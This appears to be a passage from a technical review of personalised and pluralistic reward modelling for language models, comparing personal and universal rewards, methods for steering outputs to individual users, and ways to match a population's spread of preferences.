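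Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length played a part in many disagreements between annotators. In Community Alignment, however, predicting that the annotator will always choose the response with more words is correct for only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. Probably the same person wants a long answer to one question and a short one to the next, and a universal reward can learn this preference because it depends on the prompt. Two equal groups, one preferring long answers and the other short ones, could also produce this figure. But if those groups were stable and the embedding captured length, the personal deviations should have captured the split, as they did with the planted groups.

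Too few choices per person could reasonably explain the result on PRISM, but not the one on Community Alignment, where even people with 250 pairs gained nothing. The number of people may matter more. Eight factors over a 4,096-dimensional embedding have 32,768 shared parameters, and the 200 participants supplied roughly 27,000 training pairs. If one person in fifty holds a particular taste, about four of the participants would hold it. In Chen and colleagues' bound for unseen users, the term for the shared parts of the model also shrinks only with more people, and Kang's condition concerns how varied the users are, not how many questions each one answers.

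For some prompts, annotators' tastes have little effect on which response they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, uses a pair from PRISM as its running example, in which a participant asked who the South African president was. The older model Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred GPT-4's answer, as nearly anyone would. A single example doesn't show how common such pairs are, but when a dataset pairs a weak model with a strong one, annotators will often choose based on quality rather than taste.

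PRISM's design also lets a universal reward account for some of the differences between people. Suppose participants who ask about religion tend to be religious and to like answers that take faith seriously. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score such answers highly for questions about religion without knowing who is asking. The personal part of the model can then add only the differences that can't be predicted from the prompt.

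The estimated shared preference also depends heavily on the dataset. The population reward that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for the one fitted to Community Alignment itself and 63.6% for the existing reward model. The gap could come from differences in the participants, the prompts or the models that wrote the answers. If it comes from the participants, their preferences differ more between the two groups than within each.

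Personal models could help more where the task itself is personal. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators rated answers that a language model had tailored to a particular user. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with them, and even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that future work may need user-specific reward models, but it also argues that the user should ideally be the one to judge the answers. Two annotators who disagree about an answer written for somebody else may have the same tastes but picture that person differently.

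The last explanation is that the models were limited. Eldagla and colleagues took their embeddings from a reward model that other researchers had trained on pooled preferences. This training favors features that most people like or dislike. A feature that half of the people like and half dislike does not improve pooled accuracy, so the network may have discarded it, in which case personal weights could not recover it. The deviations are also linear in the embedding, so they would miss, for example, a preference for both very short and very long answers.

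This objection applies much less to Rezk and colleagues. They trained the language model, through a small number of added weights, along with the personal parameters, and they included VPL and PAL, whose rewards need not be linear in the embedding. Neither VPL nor PAL beat the better universal reward. But their participants had made only about 20 choices each, while Eldagla and colleagues' participants had made hundreds. Neither experiment combined a trainable network with hundreds of choices per person, which would give a personal model its best chance.

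Researchers might learn more from a better dataset than from a better model. If several people judged the same pairs, and each judged some of them twice, researchers could use the comparison that Saravanan and colleagues propose to separate stable differences between people from inconsistency. The colour study came close to this design, since every respondent judged every pair in both orders, and it is also the study in which personal parameters proved useful.

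## Tests of steering a model's answers to one person

A personal reward model scores text but does not generate it, so even a perfect one won't change the answers a user gets until a developer uses it to guide the language model's output. Rezk and colleagues argue that most research on personal rewards leaves this step out and assumes that predicting people's choices better will lead to better answers.

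### From a fitted reward to an answer

The simplest way to steer a language model's answers with a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them using the user's weights, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Suppose the language model has written four answers, and the reward model has two factors, plain wording and detail. The first user gives plain wording a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2, and the second gives plain wording 0.2 and detail 0.8.

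| Answer | Plain wording | Detail | Score for first reader | Score for second reader | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first reader gets answer 1 and the second gets answer 3. A developer who weighted the two factors equally for everyone would show both of them answer 2. The weights do not have to be exact, since anyone with a weight below 1/3 on plain wording gets answer 3 and anyone with a weight above 2/3 gets answer 1. If the language model had also written an answer scoring 3 on plain wording and 4 on detail, everyone would get it. Personal weights therefore matter only when no candidate scores highest on every factor.

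Best-of-n can only choose among the answers the language model happens to write. If 1% of its answers have the style a user wants, the chance of finding at least one is 15% among 16 samples and 47% among 64. The amount of computation also grows with n. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measured the time taken on a single graphics processor with a language model of 7 billion parameters. Writing 64 short texts took 0.65 seconds, and writing 64 long answers took about 11 seconds. Scoring 64 candidates with an ordinary reward model of about 8 billion parameters took another 2.4 seconds on average.

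Guided decoding writes only one answer but consults the reward model along the way. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, guided decoding takes the k most probable next tokens, gives each candidate v the score

ln π(v | x, text so far) + λ · rᵢ(x, text so far + v)

and adds the token with the highest score to the text. The number λ sets the strength of the guidance. If the language model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the logarithms differ by 1.10, so with λ = 1 the reward must favour the second token by more than 1.10 to change the outcome. The reward model has to score k fragments at every step. It also has to judge them fairly, although it learned from complete answers, and the first half of a sentence reveals little about whether the whole answer will be too long.

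A developer can instead train the language model itself, running RLHF separately for each user to give everyone their own model, or at least their own adapter (a small set of added parameters). Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FleetPilot* that the work of training, storing and switching between adapters grows with the number of users, and that an adapter goes out of date when the user's tastes change. Rezk and colleagues consider separate reinforcement learning for each user infeasible at scale.

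A cheaper alternative is to train one policy that takes the user weights w as an input. Training draws many different weights and maximises the average of

w₁s₁(x, y) + … + w_Ks_K(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x, w) / π₀(y | x) )

where s₁ to s_K are the reward factors. Afterwards, each answer costs no more than an ordinary one, and a new user only needs weights. The solution of the penalised objective given earlier for DPO shows what such a policy has to learn. For weights that add up to one, it is

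π(y | x, w) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ · … · π_K(y | x)^w_K

where π_k is the best policy for factor k alone. An answer that one of these policies almost never gives is therefore unlikely for anyone with a substantial weight on that factor. The training has to cover all the combinations of weights that users might have, and the developer must repeat it if the factors change.

| Route | Stored for each person | Work for each answer |
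|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | K weights | write and score n answers |
| Guided decoding | K weights | write one answer, scoring k fragments per token |
| Policy that takes weights as input | K weights | write one answer |
| Separate policy | an adapter | write one answer |
| Examples in the prompt | past choices or texts | read a longer prompt and write one answer |

The method in the last row needs no reward model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, notes that developers can put a user's past interactions or stated preferences into the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Learned user weights are worth training only if they work better than this.

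### From reward accuracy to policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues tested guided decoding with several of the personal models described above. To check whether a reward still separates good answers from bad ones once it is part of the decoding rule, they defined policy accuracy. They add up the decoding score over all the tokens of a response:

S(x, y) = Σ [ ln π(token | x, earlier tokens) + λ · rᵢ(x, text up to and including the token) ]

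Policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher S. Reward accuracy uses only rᵢ, evaluated once on the complete response.

Their first test used the Reddit summaries with planted preferences for long or short texts. The reward models had 135 million parameters and guided language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, smallest language model | Policy accuracy, largest language model |
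|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | not tested | not tested |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Universal reward, scored at the last token | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Language model without guidance | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

PAL predicted choices best, but Rezk and colleagues could not use it for guided decoding in their set-up. LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy. With guidance from the other three rewards in the table, the ranking was worse than with the language model's own probabilities alone. Kendall's rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.31 with the smallest language model and below 0.1 with the other two. A correlation of 0.08 means that two methods picked at random come in the same order on both measures only 54% of the time. These correlations are imprecise because they cover just eight methods.

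The formula may also distort this test. Every extra token lowers the sum of log probabilities, so S depends on length, and length decides every choice in this dataset. Rezk and colleagues scored the language model without guidance by the average per token instead, which removes that dependence. Some of the apparent harm from guidance could come from how they computed the score. LoRe's result is still convincing, because always choosing the longer summary would be right only about 70% of the time.

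On the real choices in PRISM, no personal model beat the better universal reward at prediction, and personal models had little advantage in guidance either. VPL had the highest policy accuracy with only two of the four language models tried, though Rezk and colleagues emphasise that it did so despite its lower reward accuracy. Its largest lead over the universal reward, 66.4% against 64.5%, amounts to fewer than three of the 139 test pairs.

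### Writing a researcher's titles

Policy accuracy is measured on responses that the guided model did not write. To test the model's own writing, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. In each preference pair, the researcher's title is the preferred answer and the title of a similar paper is the rejected one. The models learned from 485 researchers and then adapted to 126 new ones, with about 49 pairs each. The language model then wrote a title for an abstract, and Rezk and colleagues compared it with the researcher's title.

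Their main measure was ROUGE-1, which counts the single words two texts share. Suppose the real title is "Learning metrics from pairwise comparisons" and the model writes "Metric learning from human comparisons". If "metric" and "metrics" count as different words, three of the five words match, so the score is 60 out of 100.

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5 billion parameters | ROUGE-1, 3 billion | ROUGE-1, 7 billion |
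|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Universal reward, scored at the last token | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

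The universal reward and LoRe differ by about 20 points in reward accuracy, but the titles written with them were equally close to the real ones. Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking and writing are decoupled. A simpler explanation is that neither reward influenced the writing much. The two ROUGE-1 scores differ by 0.03 or less at every model size, which would be a strange coincidence if two quite different rewards were strongly affecting the choice of words. Rezk and colleagues also chose λ for each reward partly by its ROUGE-1 score, so they would have ended up with weak guidance if strong guidance harmed the titles. If so, the experiment shows that they could not get useful personal guidance from these rewards, but it does not show that a more accurate reward guides writing no better than a less accurate one.

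Policy accuracy was no better at predicting how well the models wrote. At 7 billion parameters, a universal reward averaged over tokens reached a policy accuracy of 78.4%, the highest of the guided models, but its titles scored only 38.9. Results for VPL and the alternating version of LoRe also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 14 and 8 points, so some runs probably failed outright.

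Scoring guided text with the same reward model that guided it would have hidden all this. When Rezk and colleagues did so, the universal reward scored its own guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the real improvement at 7 billion parameters was half a point of ROUGE-1. Guided decoding favors text that the reward model scores highly, including text it scores too highly by mistake, so scores from the same model cannot reveal the mistake.

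The gain from putting examples in the prompt grew with the language model's size, from slightly below zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.4 points at 7 billion. With eight retrieved examples, the largest model scored 48.9, about 3 points above the best personal reward. Rezk and colleagues therefore recommend retrieved examples over personal rewards for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

P-DPO, the only policy in this test with a personal input, learns a short profile for each user and feeds it to the language model. Its titles scored 40.7. Rezk and colleagues list the same score for all four model sizes, so they probably trained P-DPO only on the smallest, where it scored 0.3 points above the unguided model. This is too little evidence to judge the approach.

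### Whether the title test is fair

Titles are a narrow task because the abstract largely determines what a title is about, and the researcher's taste affects only the phrasing. The universal reward's accuracy of 85% is consistent with this, since a model can usually identify the right title by checking which one matches the abstract. PAL and LoRe are meant for differences such as length or tone in open-ended answers, which can vary much less in a title of a dozen words.

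Word overlap is also a crude measure of taste. A title can match the researcher's style and still score badly because its words differ, and repeating the abstract's technical terms raises the score. This may favor retrieved examples, which come from the researcher's papers on similar subjects and share some of those terms. At 7 billion parameters, random examples from the same researcher raised the score by 2.0 points and retrieval added another 1.5, so a good part of the gain may come from shared vocabulary. Showing the model another researcher's titles on the same subject would reveal how much of the gain is specific to the researcher.

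The comparison was also uneven in model size. A reward model of 0.5 billion parameters guided language models up to 14 times as large. It conveyed information about a person only through a few weights, while the prompt contained the person's own titles. A larger reward model might give better guidance, though the trend in the table suggests that larger language models would also make better use of examples.

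Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, find that reward models given a user's past comparisons in the prompt fail to capture which answer the user preferred in each one. They instead update temporary, user-specific parameters on those comparisons before scoring a new pair. Their study tests predicting preferences rather than writing answers, but it suggests that a model can be given a person's choices and still learn little from them. Copying the style of past titles may be easier than inferring a person's taste from comparisons.

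Du and colleagues run the language model twice on an old query and its recorded answer, once with context about the user and once with irrelevant context, and store the difference between the internal activations. For a new query, they retrieve the differences from similar old queries and add them to the activations while the model writes. They report better results than the methods they compared it with, especially for users with little history. The method has no reward model and no fitted user weights, so, like prompting, it is an alternative to ideal point and factor models.

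### Choosing among 64 candidates

Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-n because they considered it too slow for personalised text. Best-of-n needs scores only for complete answers, so including it could have helped show whether the rewards were bad or guided decoding made poor use of them.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested best-of-n on nine datasets that include headlines, paper titles, tweets, long answers to personal questions and explanations of why a user would like a product. The language model wrote 64 candidates per prompt. They measured how close each candidate was to a reference text for that user with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. When they used the reference to pick the closest candidate, the score kept rising up to 64 samples. Picking with any of four general reward models, most with 8 billion parameters, achieved at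 most 23% of that gain, and on the long answers it was no better than picking at random.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao conclude that the language model can already write personal answers and that the main difficulty is selecting them. This conclusion is probably too optimistic. The largest of 64 random numbers is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 64 candidates would look much better than a typical one even if the differences came from word choices nobody could have predicted, and no selector could recover that part of the gain.

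Their own selector is a small network with 2.8 million parameters. It learns to predict a candidate's ROUGE-L score from the language model's separate embeddings of the prompt, the user's profile and the candidate. It fits no parameters to individual users and needs no record of their choices. On the product and business explanations, they compared it with personal reward models of about the same size.

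| Selector, best of 64 | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no choices from the user | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Language model as judge, no user description | 20.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

The figures are ROUGE-L scores out of 100. The last row is close to what a random pick would give, so all the trained selectors helped, in some cases a great deal. To test whether the personal parameters produced the gain, Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave each user the parameters fitted to somebody else. The scores changed by at most 0.08 points, whereas swapping the two readers' weights in the example with four answers would give each reader the answer the other wanted. The gain therefore came from what the selectors had learned about good explanations in general.

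Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute this to the prompt, which already contained the user's profile when the language model wrote the candidates. The profile may have left little for personal weights to improve. Alternatively, the users may not have differed much in ways the selectors could detect, which would agree with what Eldagla and colleagues found when they predicted real annotators' choices with a stranger's reward. Repeating the exchange with candidates written without a profile would help to distinguish these explanations. The pairs used to fit the personal models also came from ROUGE-L scores, not users' choices, so the test provides little evidence about weights fitted to real choices.

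The experiment supports the suspicion that guided decoding makes poor use of a reward. Ma, Zhang and Zhao also used their small network to guide the language model's writing directly, but only at tokens where the model was uncertain. On most datasets, this worked about as well as choosing the best of one to four samples, and for headlines it did worse than a single sample.

### Answers that meet a person's stated needs

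*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on content instead of wording. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy and relevance, but on the personal points the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

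Gemini 3 Flash had the best reward accuracy, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle. With the list of points in the prompt, it chose correctly at least 97.8% of the time in every subject area. In the main test, the models saw no information about the user, so the 75.94% doesn't measure how well Gemini 3 Flash inferred the user's needs. The models could still beat chance because some of the personal points are things most people want. For example, one user wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which would improve almost any answer to a question about trouble at work.

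Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made the general reward models less accurate on average. When a separate model first turned those questions into a guess at what the user wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. Information about a person can therefore help, but the reward models could not extract it from the raw questions.

PAL scored between 49% and 51% with an 8-billion-parameter language model, no better than guessing. Ma, Gao and colleagues changed PAL from its designers' version because each user had only one question. They could not fit user weights to past choices, so they trained a network to predict the weights from a profile, and in the main test the profile was missing too. The result is therefore almost no evidence about how PAL performs with weights fitted to a person's own comparisons.

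Ma, Gao and colleagues also tested whether reward models that are more accurate on their benchmark steer a model to better answers. They used six general reward models to steer a small language model, both by best-of-16 and by reinforcement learning, and had a larger language model check the answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 or less for two earlier benchmarks. These correlations are higher but still weak, and with only six models, a random ranking would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

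The same experiment illustrates the risk of training a policy on an imperfect reward. With the best reward model, the average score for covering the users' points rose from 0.14 to 0.23 with best-of-16 and to 0.33 with reinforcement learning. With the largest reward model, the score on arts questions rose from 0.12 to 0.15 with best-of-16 but fell to 0.01 with reinforcement learning. Ma, Gao and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, which made such a drop more likely. Best-of-n cannot go as far wrong, because it only chooses among answers written by the original model. A developer who trained a policy for many user weights would have to watch for failures that occur at only some of those weights.

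### What human readers think

Most of these tests measure word overlap or use a language model as the judge. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three human annotators compared ordinary answers with personalised ones from five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts for the personalised answers contained facts about a real user that most annotators had already judged relevant to the question. The annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the ordinary ones. Personalisation slightly improved the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average, but made those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

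A system that selected the facts itself would probably do worse. The annotators considered about 20% of the candidate facts relevant to a given question, while the language models selected between 40% and 60%. Before additional training, one small model selected the fact that a user was creative for use in answering a simple factual question.

Language models also overrated the personalised answers when they acted as judges. Several gave higher marks to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's interests, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while human annotators showed little preference for such mentions. Even the strongest judge's ratings correlated at only about 0.37 with the human ratings. A personalisation method that scores well with a language-model judge may therefore have learned mainly to mention the user.

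These results weaken the case for prompting as a general solution but do not contradict the title test. A language model can see from past titles how a person writes, but it has to infer from a list of facts what the person would want. The study did not test fitted user weights, so it does not establish whether they would have done better. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers.

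## Matching the spread of preferences in a population

Steering gives each user the answer that suits them, while distributional output should match the spread of preferences in a population. If 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, about 60 of every 100 samples should be A.

### Why one reward does not give the right shares

A universal reward does record the split, since its fitted gap between A and B is ln(60/40) = 0.405. Whether the split survives into the output depends on the last step of training. Under the penalised objective, an answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), as in the derivation of DPO. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are

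e^(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

| Drift penalty β | Odds of A | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55.1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% |

The population is the same in every row, but the output matches it only at β = 1. Developers choose β for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent. Imai and colleagues, for example, kept it at 0.1 for ordinary DPO. With no penalty, the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability, as Raheja and Pochhi explain. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and notes that it happens even when preferences are split 51 to 49. Best-of-n sampling has a similar problem. If the starting model produces A half the time, best-of-n sampling with the universal reward selects A whenever at least one of the n candidates is A, so A's share is 75% with two candidates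 and 94% with four.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it already writes A 90% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to 93%, and no value of β lowers it to 60%, because the reward always favours A. Real starting models are never evenly split. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, they partly match the opinions in the text they learned from, which come from a different population than the annotators.

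*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) illustrates the narrowing with three stories that a model wrote about a doctor and a close relative, all of which begin with a "Dr. Amelia". The paper's remedy separates the drift penalty's two functions by giving variety its own weighted term, the entropy of the output. The share of A still depends on that weight.

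*On the Algorithmic Bias* defines a preference-matching policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. For A and B this is 60% and 40%, as desired. With three answers, the policy can still fail to match the population's preferences. In the earlier example, half of the people rank the answers a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pairwise rate is 50%, so all three scores are equal and the policy writes b a third of the time, even though nobody in that population likes b best.

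### Drawing a person first

A fitted mixture can supply the spread of preferences that a single reward lacks. For each request, the system draws a type of person at random, with probability equal to that type's share of the population, and then answers for that type using any of the methods for steering to one person. Suppose sixty people in a hundred have a reward gap of 4 in favour of A, and the other forty have a gap of 4 in favour of B. The system writes A 59.6% of the time when the drift penalty β is 1, and 60.0% of the time when β is 0.1. The penalty now has little effect because the spread comes from the random draw.

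In the wavering crowd, by contrast, all hundred people lean towards A with a gap of 0.405, so every draw gives the same reward, and with β = 0.1 the same procedure outputs A 98.3% of the time. This is sensible if the aim is to show what people prefer, since everybody prefers A, but wrong if the aim is to reproduce how often they choose each answer. A developer therefore has to decide which aim "matching the population" refers to.

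With ideal points, the system draws a user's point at random and writes the answer nearest to it. If half of the users want 100 words and half want 500, half of the answers will be 100 words long and half will be 500, whereas maximizing the average reward would make every answer 300 words long. In a model such as PAL, which represents each user as a weighted mix of prototypes, the system should draw a user and apply that user's weights, rather than draw a prototype. If every user had equal weights on prototypes at 100 and 500 words, they would all want 300 words, but a system that drew prototypes would only write answers of 100 or 500.

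The shares have to be accurate, and they have to count people, not comparisons. If each of the sixty supplies 10 comparisons and each of the forty supplies 50, then 77% of the data favours B. Annotator identifiers make it possible to correct this, but anonymous pairwise choices do not, in general, determine the shares of hidden types. The annotators also have to resemble the population that the developer wants to match. About 40 screened contractors, as in the InstructGPT project, cannot represent a country. Reweighting helps if the developer knows how the annotators differ from the population, but it cannot recover a preference that no annotator has.

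Scores also need a common scale across people, at least when the drift penalty is strong. Suppose the forty people who prefer B answer carelessly, so that their fitted gap is 1.33 instead of 4. With β = 1, a draw from this group produces B only 79% of the time, and A's overall share rises to 67%. A weak penalty removes the problem because each draw almost always gives the person's favourite, so only how each person ranks the answers matters.

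Real annotators pose a harder problem, because Eldagla and colleagues found that modeling personal deviations did not improve accuracy on PRISM and Community Alignment. If a fitted model assigns everyone nearly the same reward, sampling a person from it changes little, and the output will be about as narrow as under a universal reward, even though the annotators often disagreed.

### A spread of scores for each answer

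In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues use one model for everyone but have it predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to represent variation from hidden context, including who is choosing, rather than uncertainty from limited data, so it should stay wide even with more data.

They tried two versions. The first describes the scores of an answer a by a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), both computed by the network. The probability that a beats b is then

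Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The second, called categorical, fixes a list of evenly spaced scores and has the network give each one a probability. Both versions train by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

As with MixDPO, estimating the spread requires comparing an answer with several others, not just one. If half of the people love an answer and half hate it, it wins about half of the time against both weak and strong rivals. A wide distribution of scores can reproduce this pattern, unlike a single score.

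Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this on artificial answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either double the number or zero, with equal probability. An answer at 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9, but half of the time its utility is zero and it loses to almost every other answer, so its Borda count is no higher than that of an answer at 0.4. Ordinary training ranked the answers by Borda count. Distributional preference learning correctly estimated a wide spread of utilities for answers above 0.8.

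Siththaranjan and colleagues' main experiment concerned jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. In Anthropic's HH dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. The researchers took pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured the model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

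| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Universal, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Universal, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the cautious rows, a reply's score is the first percentile of its predicted distribution, so only 1% of the predicted scores fall below it. A helpful but harmful reply scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so its first percentile is low. Without this step, both versions did worse than the universal reward, so the gain comes from combining the predicted spread with caution.

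The method also detected that the combined data mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies explain. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

This is good evidence that the method can find one large, hidden conflict. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and the test scored ready-made replies without training a language model on the new reward. Caution also suits questions of safety better than questions of taste, because a rule based on the lowest 1% of scores gives a tiny minority a near veto. For questions of style, it would favour answers that nobody minds.

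Modelling a distribution of scores for each answer also doesn't ensure that the system's outputs match the spread of preferences in the population. The system could draw a score for every answer and output the answer with the highest score, which for a single pair reproduces the fitted win rate. But the model treats the scores of different answers as independent, so it misses that the people who love a are the ones who hate c. Suppose half the population ranks the answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. If a and c each score 2 or 0 with equal probability and b always scores 1, these distributions fit all three pairwise rates. A quarter of the time, however, a and c both score 0, and the system outputs b, which is nobody's favourite.

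### A few reward functions that vote like the annotators

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve the relationships among answers by using several complete reward functions, with weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, two functions are enough, one with weight 0.6 that scores A higher and one with weight 0.4 that scores B higher. To get distributional output, the developer trains a policy for each function and, at each request, samples a policy with probability equal to its function's weight.

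The main theorem is that, for any ε, some set of order 1/ε reward functions has a mean squared error of at most ε between its votes and the annotators', regardless of how many annotators or prompts there are. As in an opinion poll, suppose k annotators are drawn at random and their own reward functions vote with equal weight. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers the first answer, the squared error is on average p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With k = 25, the squared error averages at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Some draw of 25 must do at least as well as the average, so a set with this accuracy exists.

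Developers cannot use the theorem to find such a set, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt with all the shares known. They also prove that removing extreme functions causes only a limited loss of calibration, but this guarantee is weak for divided populations. With ε = 0.01 and their strictness parameter at 3, a function counts as extreme only if its rate of disagreement with people's choices exceeds 0.4 plus three times the lowest achievable rate. If that lowest rate is 0.2 or higher, the threshold is at least 1, so no function counts as extreme.

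The procedure builds the set of reward models one at a time. The first model is trained on the observed vote shares. If it prefers A on a pair where A received 60% of the votes, its vote of 1 is too high by 0.4, so the next model's training pushes it towards B on that pair. After adding each model, the procedure adjusts the weight on every model in the set. It doesn't need annotators' names, but it needs several votes on every pair, which most preference datasets lack or have reduced to a majority label.

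Eight models, each starting from Llama-3-8B, were fitted on each of four datasets. Three datasets have human votes (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit summaries), and the fourth, PersonalLLM, has simulated votes. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward functions had a lower squared error than any single reward function that always picks one answer over the other, and the gains levelled off at about six functions.

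That benchmark is easy to beat when majorities are small. On a pair with a majority share p, a function that sides with the majority has an error of (1 − p)². Two equally weighted functions that contradict each other on every pair always predict a 50–50 split, so their error is (p − 0.5)². The second error minus the first is p − 0.75, so these two uninformative functions have the lower average error wherever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The result means more on the Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%, though that dataset has only 3,217 pairs. The benchmark also does not allow for probabilistic predictions. A universal Bradley-Terry reward that gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred would have no error on a pair that splits 60–40 in that response's favor.

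Halpern and colleagues also had each function rank 100 continuations of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed substantially. The eight functions are therefore not copies of one reward, but functions with partly random rankings would also differ. They acknowledge that calibration on pairs does not guarantee the right shares when people choose among three or more answers. The method also assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, so if annotators wavered between two answers, it would represent them as two groups with opposite preferences.

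### When one model has to serve everybody

Sometimes a developer can neither steer nor leave the choice of population to chance, and has to state a rule for combining people's preferences. Different rules can give very different results. Suppose each person gets a reward of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other, and there is no drift penalty. In the last column, the forty who prefer B care five times as much, so they get a reward of 5 from it.

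| Rule | Share of A, equal strength | Share of A, the forty care more |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 83% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 100% |
| Draw a person and give their favourite | 60% | 60% |

The best argument for the average is that it counts everyone once and lets a minority with a great deal at stake outweigh a majority that hardly minds. It also passes Shirali and colleagues' test that arbitrary constants in the rewards should not affect the result. But using it requires knowing how strongly people feel, and if everyone feels equally strongly, the forty get nothing.

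The argument for favouring the worst-off group is that no group, however small, can be sacrificed for the rest. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first. The weakness of the rule is that group sizes have no effect, so a split of 99 to 1 would also produce A and B equally often. The rule is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In the last column, the forty get their answer less often because they care more about it, and so need only a few B answers to draw level with the sixty. Adding 1 to both of the forty's rewards in the equal-strength case changes none of their choices, but they are then never worse off than the sixty, so the rule gives A every time.

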